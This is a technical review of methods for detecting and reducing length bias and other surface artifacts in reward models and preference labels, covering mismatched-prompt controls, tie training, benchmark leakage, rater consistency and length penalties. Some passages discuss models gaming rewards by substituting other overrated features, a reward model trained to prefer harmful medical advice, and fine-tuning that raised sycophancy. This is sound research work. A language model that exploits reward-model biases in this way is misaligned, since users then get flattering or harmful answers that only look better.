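An auditor who doubts that an edit is harmless can leave both responses alone and change the prompt. For example, the auditor could take the two answers about sleeping better, one a single sentence and the other a list of steps under headings, and score both as replies to a question about mending a bicycle tyre. Neither helps the cyclist, so they should tie. If the list still wins, and keeps winning when the question is about tax or cookery, the preference must come from the answers themselves rather than from how well they fit the question.

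### Scoring two answers against the wrong prompt

In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues proposed this comparison as a gauge of bias in preference data. They write it as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x′), with x′ ≠ x

where x is the prompt that the responses were written for and x′ is a prompt from another example. A value of 0.5 means no preference. Any other value is a sign of what they call artifacts, features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase that depend only on the responses.

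Ordinary training data cannot always reveal such a bias, because both responses in each pair are on topic. Liu and colleagues show that if quality and an artifact are perfectly correlated, a model can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. A mismatched prompt breaks the correlation because it makes the answers irrelevant without changing their length.

A simple model shows how to read the result. Suppose the score is a sum

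r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(y)

where q is how well the response serves the prompt and a depends on the response alone. If q is equal for two off-topic answers, the difference between their scores is a(y₁) − a(y₂). If the list leads by 1.2 on the sleep question and by an average of 0.5 on 20 unrelated questions, then 0.5 of its original lead came from the answer alone. Averaging matters because an answer may suit one of the questions by accident.

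A single pair is still weak evidence about length, since the list may also be better written. The auditor would need to repeat the comparison with many pairs and regress the off-topic lead on the difference in length. The subtraction also assumes that a(y) is the same on and off topic, which restates the shared-bias condition.

The test also needs a positive control. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of selecting responses across prompts, includes a possible one. It measures how often a response scores higher with its own prompt than with any of several wrong prompts. With four wrong prompts, a model that ignored the prompt would succeed 20 per cent of the time. However, a prompt that gets high scores with most responses could win for that reason, rather than because it matches the response.

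### Mismatched prompts as training data

Liu and colleagues used mismatched prompts mainly to train a better reward model. For each prompt, they combined its own two responses with four from two other randomly chosen examples. These six responses make 15 pairs, which they labeled by rule.

| Responses written for the prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | The original choice |
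| One | 8 | The on-topic response wins |
| Neither | 6 | Tie |

Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. A tie counts as 0.5, so the filter keeps a tie only if the model gives one response a probability of 0.7 or more. The dataset grew from about 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million, which implies that they kept roughly a third of the pairs they checked. The ordinary model's predictions were therefore often off by at least 0.2 on mismatched prompts, although this figure includes both ties and pairs that the on-topic response should have won.

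The new reward model, also called RRM, raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. With RRM's labels, the language model's answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, an estimate that adjusts for length, rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent.

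The ties contributed little to this. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the win rate was 51.7 per cent and the average length was 1,722 characters. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the version without ties did slightly better. Most of the gain must have come from pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. The winner in such a pair can easily be the shorter response, so length becomes a poor predictor of the label. In the original data, the chosen response was longer in about 60 per cent of pairs, and the added pairs brought that share closer to half.

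Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen responses, then trained both kinds of reward model on the result. When they added the same phrase to random candidates in best-of-N sampling, RRM selected those candidates less often than the ordinary model did. This is cleaner evidence than the change in length, because the phrase clearly doesn't make an answer better.

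### Irrelevant questions in CROME

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes ties from more similar answers. Its method, CROME, uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as accuracy or conciseness, and to rewrite answers so that one quality at a time improves or worsens. These pairs have a winner and train the reward model to respond to real differences. CROME also puts two answers under a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. In one example, two summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a play by John Fletcher, become replies to a programmer's question about two standards for connecting devices.

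For a tie, the training loss is

loss = −½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when either answer leads by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and their own version of RRM, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives results for models that read both responses together. The length rows cover RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter by at least the stated number of tokens (words or parts of words).

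| Test | Ordinary model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy (%) | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Correct response shorter by 20 tokens or more (%) | 65.3 | 68.6 | 83.1 |
| Correct response shorter by 100 tokens or more (%) | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| RewardBench 2, score on Ties questions | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |

When the correct response is shorter, the ordinary model's accuracy is about 16 points below its average, RRM's is 14 points below its own, and CROME's is only 5 below. The comparison is rough because the average gives each category its own weight, but such a large difference suggests that CROME relies less on length. But an aversion to long answers would produce the same pattern. Ruling this out would also require the accuracy on pairs where the correct response is longer.

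It is also hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the ties. Srivastava and colleagues tried other kinds of ties, such as paraphrases of the same answer, and a version with no ties. Irrelevant questions gave the best result, 5.4 points above RRM on RewardBench. Ties did better here than in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, perhaps because CROME has no pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. But RewardBench measures overall accuracy, so the comparison does not show that the ties reduced length bias.

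### Which ties change a model

Some ties have no effect on training at all. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study pairs of equally good responses to the same prompt that differ only in spurious features. They work with DPO, where the implied reward of a response depends on how much more likely training has made it. The tie loss is the same as in CROME, and its slope is

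slope = ½ tanh(Δ/2)

If the model already scores the two responses equally, the slope of the loss is zero and training on the pair changes nothing. The slope is 0.05 at a score difference of 0.2, 0.38 at a difference of 2, and 0.48 at a difference of 4. Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues prove that someone who knows only these differences does best by training on the ties where they are largest. Training on an individual tie can still make the model rely more on spurious features, because weakening one feature may strengthen another.

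They tested this rule on a small language model that recommends hotels. The correct choice depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were associated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. With 500 ties chosen for their large differences, the model was right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer response usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4 per cent with the chosen ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

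Moya and colleagues could construct exact ties in these tasks. With natural text, a large difference may mean that the pair was never a tie. Suppose that 5 per cent of 10,000 supposed ties really have a better response, and that half of these show a large difference, compared with a tenth of the true ties. A developer who selected the pairs with large differences would get 1,200, of which 250, or 21 per cent, were wrongly labelled as ties. The filter in RRM carries the same risk. The ties with the largest differences are therefore the most worth reading before an auditor calls them evidence of bias.

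### Whether two off-topic answers are equally bad

Two answers written for other prompts are not always equally bad, and refusals are the clearest example. "I can't help with that", written in reply to a request for malware, is also a good reply to a request for poison, so it should arguably beat a soup recipe there. An off-topic answer can also be dangerous, offensive or impossible to follow, which would justify a lower score whatever the question.

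The rule that an on-topic response always wins also causes a problem when the prompt asks for something harmful, because it ranks a response that complies above a harmless answer about something else. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, where they measure relevance by how well they can reconstruct the prompt from the response. Safe refusals may look less relevant than dangerous answers by this measure, so they switch it off when it conflicts too strongly with the label. The effect of RRM on safety is mixed. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 78.5 to 83.9 per cent in the original experiment, but fell from 77.5 to 74.7 per cent for the comparable model that Srivastava and colleagues trained.

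Mismatched prompts may also be too unlike the training data. An ordinary reward model has seen few off-topic answers, so it must extrapolate to score them, and its length bias may appear only when answers are on topic. Lu and colleagues found that their relevance measure matched raters' preferences only about half the time, no better than guessing. A reward model could therefore detect every off-topic answer and still rank on-topic ones by length.

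Researchers could test this by using prompts increasingly unrelated to the original question. They could pair the answers about sleep with a question about jet lag, then one about exercise, then one about bicycles. If length has much the same effect each time, it more plausibly has that effect with the original question too. The nearby prompts are weaker controls in one respect, because one answer may really be more useful to a traveller with jet lag.

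Once a developer has trained a reward model on mismatched pairs, a tie on similar pairs is no longer independent evidence. The model may have learned to ignore length only when both answers are off topic. New pairs made the same way would not reveal this, but a different kind of test might, such as the RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter. Moya and colleagues keep some ties out of the pool they select from, but make them with the same changes to the same features. Their test in which the spurious features point to the worse response is more demanding.

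### Ties questions in RewardBench 2

Developers can use ties from a published benchmark instead of writing their own. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 has questions with several correct answers, such as one asking for the name of a house in the Harry Potter books. A reward model should prefer any correct answer to a wrong one without strongly favouring one of the correct answers.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that length still predicts which answers are right. They had a language model propose simple surface features, written as short computer programs, and kept those associated with the benchmark's labels in two separate samples. Answers much longer than the question had 2.0 times the odds of being wrong that the other answers had. Of these long answers, 84 per cent were wrong, which implies about 72 per cent for the rest.

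Ravuru and Srivastava connect this with the known tendency of reward models to favour length, but the association runs the other way. Their result is about the benchmark, since they did not score any reward model on these questions. A bias against long answers would help a reward model on this benchmark, while the usual length bias would hurt it. Some of the association may also come from differences between questions, if those that call for long answers have more wrong options.

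Some other parts of the benchmark have stronger associations between features of a response and whether it is correct. In the Focus part, responses of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the mathematics part, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 23 times the odds of being correct. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed the test. To use the Ties questions as a negative control, an auditor should compare only correct answers to the same question and check whether the longer ones score higher.

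A reward model can also score well on Ties and still have serious faults. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports that training a reward model to prefer harmful medical advice raised its Ties score from 80.5 to 83.1. The same model preferred the harmful response in 87.6 per cent of pairs from eight areas of advice.

### A control set with unmatched responses

The politeness control in that study also used pairs in which neither response should win on safety, since both gave sound medical advice. After training on these pairs, the control model preferred the harmful response in 9.5 per cent of the evaluation pairs. The original reward model never did, so the training must have caused the change. When the researchers updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, the figure was 19.4 per cent.

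Besides politeness, length or hedging could explain the result, because the researchers had not matched the responses on either. Length is probably not the explanation, because the harmful responses in the evaluation set were slightly shorter than the sound ones (174 tokens compared with 179), so a learned preference for longer responses would have favoured the sound ones. Hedging correlated fairly weakly with the control model's preferences, so it may explain only part of the 9.5 per cent.

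The politer responses were also less specific. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the politer answer left out two possible causes that the other answer named, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The study suggests this could matter because its harmful responses also tend to be more reassuring.

The training may also have weakened the model's ability to tell good advice from bad. Before training, sound responses scored an average of 37.1 higher than harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Afterwards, the average lead was 3.0 and the standard deviation 2.3. Dividing every score by the same number would not have changed any choice, but the lead shrank by a factor of 12 and the standard deviation by a factor of only 6. If the differences were normally distributed, the harmful response would now score higher in about 9 per cent of pairs. The drop in the lead is therefore enough to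 produce the residual effect, but this does not establish that it is the cause.

The main finding does not depend on the answer, since training on harmful medical or financial advice produced a preference for harm in 87.6 and 97.6 per cent of pairs. But the 9.5 per cent cannot show that a preference for politeness leads to a preference for harm. Matching the control responses on length, hedging and specificity would help. The researchers could also keep the same pairs and choose each winner by a coin flip, so that no feature of the text predicted the label. Any preference for harm that remained would be due to the training procedure.

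## What existing preference labels reveal about length and other surface features

A developer can look for length bias in labels that raters have already produced, without writing control pairs. The simplest check is to count how often the longer response won. This takes little work and uses real responses, but it doesn't hold quality constant, so an association between length and labels can have several causes.

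### A reward based only on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this association in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, with upvotes determining the winner. RLCD's labels are synthetic. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, and the loser is the one it wrote under worse instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

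For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and used it in reinforcement learning on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then repeated the training with a formula in place of the reward model:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target, falls as the response gets longer or shorter than that, and does not depend on the content. Automatic evaluators compared the language model's responses after reinforcement learning with its responses before.

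| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the labels (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after training with the formula | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate with the reward model (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate with the formula (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
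| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained responses (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. The last row is evidence against the explanation that evaluators simply liked long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for responses from the model trained with the formula, but won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length seems to have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for differing too much from the original model kept the responses from becoming repetitive, so the model had to lengthen them by adding description. The similar win rates therefore don't prove that the reward models had learned only length, since two different rewards can lead to equally good answers.

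Comparing responses of similar length is more direct. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the increase in reward occurred within groups of similar length, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on few comparable responses, because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. With a stronger penalty, which kept the responses much shorter, the WebGPT figure was 15 per cent.

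Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by balancing the training data. They discarded pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is worse than always choosing the longer response. Stack had the best outcome. Its reward model's accuracy also fell, from 70 to 61.9 per cent, but the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers that beat those from standard training 57 per cent of the time.

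Balancing may have failed on RLCD because it equalises only the overall counts, so length could still have predicted the label for certain kinds of prompt. Singhal and colleagues point to a small set of easy training examples that follow the rule "longer is better" and seem to dominate what the reward model learns.

Adding pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one worked better. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy on any dataset. Pairs of the same kind later produced most of the improvement in RRM.

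A correlation of 0.72 between length and reward does not measure how much reward a longer answer gains. A reward model trained only on which WebGPT answer was longer would learn to score the longer one higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. The correlation can still be high if the model has learned little else, because length then accounts for most of the variation in its scores.

### Adjusting for length with a regression

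Discarding pairs is wasteful, and a regression can use all of them. The one in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* uses GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on responses to 805 instructions. With the baseline model's own terms absorbed into the others, the formula is

P(tested model wins) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γₓ)

The term θ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline. The length difference between the two responses is d, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and the value stays below 1 however large the difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. To get the length-controlled win rate, one fits the formula to the judge's verdicts, sets d to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

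The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9 per cent when the model was told to be concise to 64.3 per cent when it was told to be detailed. After adjustment, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0 to 40.4 per cent.

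The adjusted rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous responses. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that the automatic judge favored longer responses more strongly than the voters did, though the voters may also have been biased toward length.

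Because the paper treats length as a mediator, the regression is meant to estimate the part of the tested model's effect that does not pass through length, which epidemiologists call a controlled direct effect. This works only if nothing else influences both length and the verdict once the regression has accounted for the model and the instruction. But a model may write both more and better answers about subjects it knows well. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of knowledge to length, and setting d to zero would remove that part of the benefit along with the effect of length.

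*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* considers what happens if someone cuts GPT-4's weak answers to a few characters and leaves its good ones alone. These responses win 3.7 per cent of comparisons, but the regression in its plain form attributes the losses to short length and estimates a win rate of 25.9 per cent at equal length. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ reduces the estimate to 12.2 per cent, which is still more than three times the raw figure.

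Reporting preference results both with and without length control is more cautious. *PRISM-X* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned to individual users' preferences. Fine-tuning added about 297 characters to responses that had averaged about 879. It also increased sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Because these changes came together, adjusting for length may also remove part of the effect of greater specificity, which could be a real improvement. A developer who found a large gap between the two results would know that the conclusion depends on how length is treated, but not which result to believe.

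### Benchmarks that surface features can solve

Problems of this kind also affect the benchmarks developers use to test reward models. Besides their experiment with edited claims, Chen and colleagues measured how well a predictor could reproduce the labels of public datasets using only length, punctuation, formatting, short sequences of characters and the number of hedging words. They call a dataset leaky if such a predictor does well. The table covers the four of their five public datasets that contain pairs, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

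| Dataset | Pairs | Labels reproduced from surface features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 2,575 | 67.4 |

On RewardBench, choosing the shorter response is right in 59.7 per cent of pairs, which accounts for about four fifths of the predictor's advantage over guessing. The predictor comes closest to chance on RM-Bench. That benchmark includes each response at three levels of style and pairs every style of the preferred response with every style of the rejected one, so style favours neither side.

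A benchmark whose labels correlate with a surface feature can hide a model's bias towards that feature by rewarding it. Suppose a reward model recognises the better response in 70 per cent of RewardBench pairs and chooses the shorter one in the rest. If the shorter response is correct in 59.7 per cent of those remaining pairs, as it is in the benchmark overall, the model's accuracy will be 70 + 0.3 × 59.7, or 87.9 per cent. An equally able model that chose at random in the remaining pairs would get 85 per cent, and one that chose the longer response would get 82.1. The benchmark would therefore rank the model biased towards brevity above the unbiased one. On neutral pairs, by contrast, the first model would choose the shorter response every time, and the unbiased model would choose it half the time.

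Chen and colleagues use a similar argument to reconcile two results from 2026. A large audit of language models as judges found almost no bias towards verbosity. In another dataset, a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than the judge did. The labels may have tracked length even though the judge was largely unbiased. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy alongside that of the best surface predictor and the level of human agreement. A reward model with 65 per cent accuracy on MT-Bench would fall below the comparison figure of 67.4 per cent.

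The MT-Bench result is the hardest to interpret because its labels are human votes. Chen and colleagues had expected human labels to leak less than labels that depend on how the responses were produced. They can't tell whether this expectation was wrong or whether people vote largely for length. Surface features might instead identify the language model that wrote a response. If stronger models have a recognisable style, a predictor could do well by detecting that style, even if the voters cared only about content.

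Knowing which features predict the labels in one dataset is not much help with another. Only two combinations of datasets had labels similar enough for Chen and colleagues to train the predictor on one and test it on the other. Agreement beyond chance was 0.16 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect, well below what the predictor achieved within a single dataset.

### What matching reveals and discards

Comparing only pairs in which a feature is equal can help show whether that feature drives a preference. When Naboulsi did this with the number of citations, the preference for post-trained outputs fell from 85.78 to 51.55 per cent. The preference model had learned from outputs of base and post-trained versions of one family of language models, not from human votes, and the 3,600 test pairs came from another family.

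The preregistered control was looser and allowed a difference of one citation. The base model averaged 0.09 citations per response and the post-trained model 1.31, so this control still allowed the typical contrast, between no citations and one. The 78.76 per cent preference that remained is therefore not good evidence that the number of citations explained little. Judging by the published figures, the preference model chose the post-trained output in about 97 per cent of pairs that differed by exactly one citation.

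Exact matching removed that contrast and three quarters of the data. Nearly all the remaining pairs were ties. About 95 per cent of the base model's responses had no citations, so an equal count usually meant neither response had any. In those pairs, the preference model's other features, such as whether the named authors and journals looked plausible, had nothing to measure.

Naboulsi concludes that these other features add almost nothing once the number of citations is equal. This holds on average, but there is little evidence about responses that contain citations. The post-trained output won 79 per cent of the 48 matched pairs that were not ties, with a confidence interval from about 66 to 88 per cent. Plausible-looking citations may well matter when both responses have some. A better test would use many pairs with, say, two citations in each response.

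A reward model with a severe length bias can score perfectly on pairs of equal length, because length can't favor either response. Such pairs are useful for finding out what else the model rewards, but measuring the size of the length bias requires pairs of different lengths, in which the responses may also differ in quality.

### How consistent raters are

If raters change their minds when they see the same pair again, their labels may not express a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 73.9 per cent if they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent if they had called it slightly better. If each rater has a favourite in every pair and chooses it with probability p each time, agreement of 68 per cent implies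 p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because there were few raters, and some changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

Raters' consistency varies a lot with the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.97 between raters. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged the similarity of two responses a second time, their scores never changed by more than one point out of five. Similarity is probably easier to judge than preference. When people compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they agreed exactly only 44 per cent of the time but contradicted each other only 10 per cent of the time, so many disagreements involved a tie. Averages are steadier than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026),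 a study of advertising in chatbot responses, split its human labels into random halves and found reliabilities of about 0.97 for overall preferences.

Random inconsistency in the labels weakens a preference for length but cannot create one. If the longer response would win 60 per cent of the time and a fifth of labels flip at random, it will win 56 per cent. But raters might choose the longer response when they can't decide, which would create a preference for length. In that case, length should predict "slightly better" choices more accurately than "much better" ones. A developer could check this in any dataset that records the strength of preference.

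Raters may also fail to notice when a label is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between two responses and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the page asking for an explanation secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91 per cent of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Asking raters for their reasons can therefore produce explanations for choices they never made, which makes it a less reliable way to separate a taste for length from a taste for detail. The result does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page no longer showed the two responses side by side.

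Wu also trained reward models on labels with a growing share of random reversals. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were reversed. With half reversed, the labels are random and contain no preference for length, so this correlation must come from the network or the way it learns, and inspecting the labels alone could not have revealed it. Training on random labels is the kind of control suggested earlier for the politeness experiment. The scores hardly differed at this point, so the correlation may describe very small differences in reward.

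Inconsistency isn't always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that in 18.6 per cent of cases, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They also warn that a consistent rater may be answering a different question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same labels on every repeat. A rater who always takes length as a sign of effort would look equally reliable.

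### Taste, confounding and copied bias

Labels can favour longer responses because people like length, because longer responses tend to be better in other ways, or because of copied bias, where a rater or labelling model mistakes length for quality and the reward model learns the mistake. The win rates of longer responses don't distinguish these explanations. Among the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, longer responses won most often in RLCD, at 63.1 per cent, although no rater compared those responses. The instructions that made one response worse must also have tended to make it shorter.

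Datasets of human choices also differ in how strongly they favour verbosity. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the association between length and human choices as consistent but modest.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, in which 1,396 people rated responses to prompts they had written in late 2023. They compared a person's ratings only across responses to the same prompt, and adjusted for which language model wrote each response. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. This was the largest association among the 12 features they measured, ahead of relevance to the prompt at 3.69.

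The comparison rules out differences between raters or prompts as explanations for the result, along with any general tendency of better language models to write more. In later turns of the conversation, people rated two responses from the same language model, and the longer one still tended to get a higher rating. But a single model's longer responses may also be its better ones, and none of these adjustments accounts for that.

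There is also evidence that preferences about length partly reflect real taste. Some participants asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that these people gave length less weight in their other conversations. By extrapolation, someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would give length roughly no weight. The pattern held when they used only feedback from before the rated conversation, so people were not just explaining ratings they had already given. It is hard to see why the weight people give to length would follow their requests if length were merely a by-product of quality.

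Other results from the same study are compatible with copied bias. Raters perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a crude measure of information per word, was almost unrelated to this perception, so raters may have used length as a cue for accuracy. But a response that is twice as long with the same density contains twice as many names and numbers, so the longer responses may have been more informative. Perceived accuracy could serve as a negative control outcome only if the longer response made no additional claims, which is not guaranteed for the PRISM responses.

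## Experiments that track outcomes which should not move

People's impressions of a response are a doubtful control outcome, because a longer response may really be more informative. A fact about the person that predates the response, such as race or citizenship, is safer because the response cannot change it. Lin and colleagues use such facts in experiments where language models simulate users. Their design is a true outcome control, although it tests the simulated users rather than reward models.

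### Simulated users whose traits change

Developers use simulated users because collecting feedback from people is slow and expensive. They give a language model a short description, such as a 30-year-old man, have it talk to two versions of an AI agent, and ask the model how satisfied it is with each. This looks like a perfectly controlled experiment because the same simulated man tries both versions.

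Lin and colleagues argue that a user simulated by a language model may become a different person depending on how the other speaker talks, which they call user drift. The model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as somebody less active if the coach speaks more generally. Any difference in satisfaction would then partly reflect the difference between the two simulated people.

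L is the description, A is the version of the agent, and X is all the user's traits, including those the description leaves out. In a real experiment, X has the same distribution P(X | L) in both conditions. A language model infers the missing traits from all the text in its context, including the agent's messages, so the distribution becomes P(X | A, L). The observed effect is the true effect plus a selection bias, which can be positive or negative.

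Their two criteria for a control outcome Z correspond to the no-effect and shared-bias conditions: in a real experiment, changing A would not change Z, and Z must depend on the unstated traits that may drift. Lin and colleagues measure the drift for each description by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

The sum runs over the possible answers z. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. If a simulated user claims to be a Democrat in 60 per cent of runs with one agent and 45 per cent with the other, and a Republican in the rest, the distance is 0.15.

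Chance also produces some distance, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They ran most descriptions 30 times in each condition, so for a trait with two equally likely answers and no drift, the expected distance would still be about 0.10. For Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran only five times per condition, it would be about 0.25. Averaging over many descriptions doesn't remove this effect, because distances cannot be negative and so don't cancel out. An analyst could find the right baseline by shuffling the runs between conditions and recalculating the distance.

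Lin and colleagues tested six language models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. In a survey experiment, the simulated user read a statement for or against prioritizing border security, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In two other experiments, an agent spoke well or badly of a book or film, and the user said how likely they were to read or watch it.

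The control outcomes included race, citizenship, party and political ideology. For the survey, Lin and colleagues added five questions about other policies, such as how high a priority terrorism should be. These are weaker controls because one of the statements mentions national security, which could make a real person think terrorism is more important.

Before any adjustment, the control answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a whole person from a conversation. This explanation fits the film experiment, where Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted, but not the survey, where Gemma-3-4B drifted most.

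To reduce the drift, they make the description more detailed:

1. Run both conditions and record the main and control answers.
2. Calculate the distance for each description and take the average.
3. If the average is above a chosen threshold, ask the simulated users about further traits.
4. For each description, pick one set of answers at random from the runs in both conditions, and add it to the description.
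5. Start again with the longer description, and stop when the distance is below the threshold or the budget runs out.

Both conditions then start from the same added details. Adding these details reduced the distance in many cases, but sometimes increased it at first. In the survey, the distance rose for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, as Lin and colleagues added region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion and then questions about the topic, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. For GPT-OSS-20B, the distance stayed mostly flat in the book and film experiments.

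The estimated effect of the treatment also changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. The control outcomes did not always reveal this drift. In the book experiment, some models' demographic answers barely differed between conditions while the estimated effect was still changing. Answers about whether the user had heard of the book did differ, but Lin and colleagues think the agent's opinion may have influenced them directly. Controls closer to the topic may detect more of the drift, but the treatment may also affect them.

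None of this measures a reward model, which returns a score and has no race or party. It could still matter for the preference labels if a developer used simulated users as raters. Given the same description of a person, the model might simulate an expert when the response is technical and a layperson when it is plain. Differences between raters would then confound the comparison of responses, even though the rater was nominally the same.

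### A length penalty and its side effects

*Reward Bias Substitution* adds a length penalty to the reward and tracks several outcomes that the penalty is not supposed to change. The concern is that if a language model can no longer gain reward by writing more, it may produce more of some other feature that the reward model overrates, which the paper calls reward bias substitution.

The experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The reward was

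r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where r is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the mathematics experiment by Fein and colleagues. The penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value. The table gives the averages.

| Outcome | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
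| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, the model also answered more trivia questions wrongly and was slightly more confident. Accuracy and confidence stayed about the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused both changes. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52.

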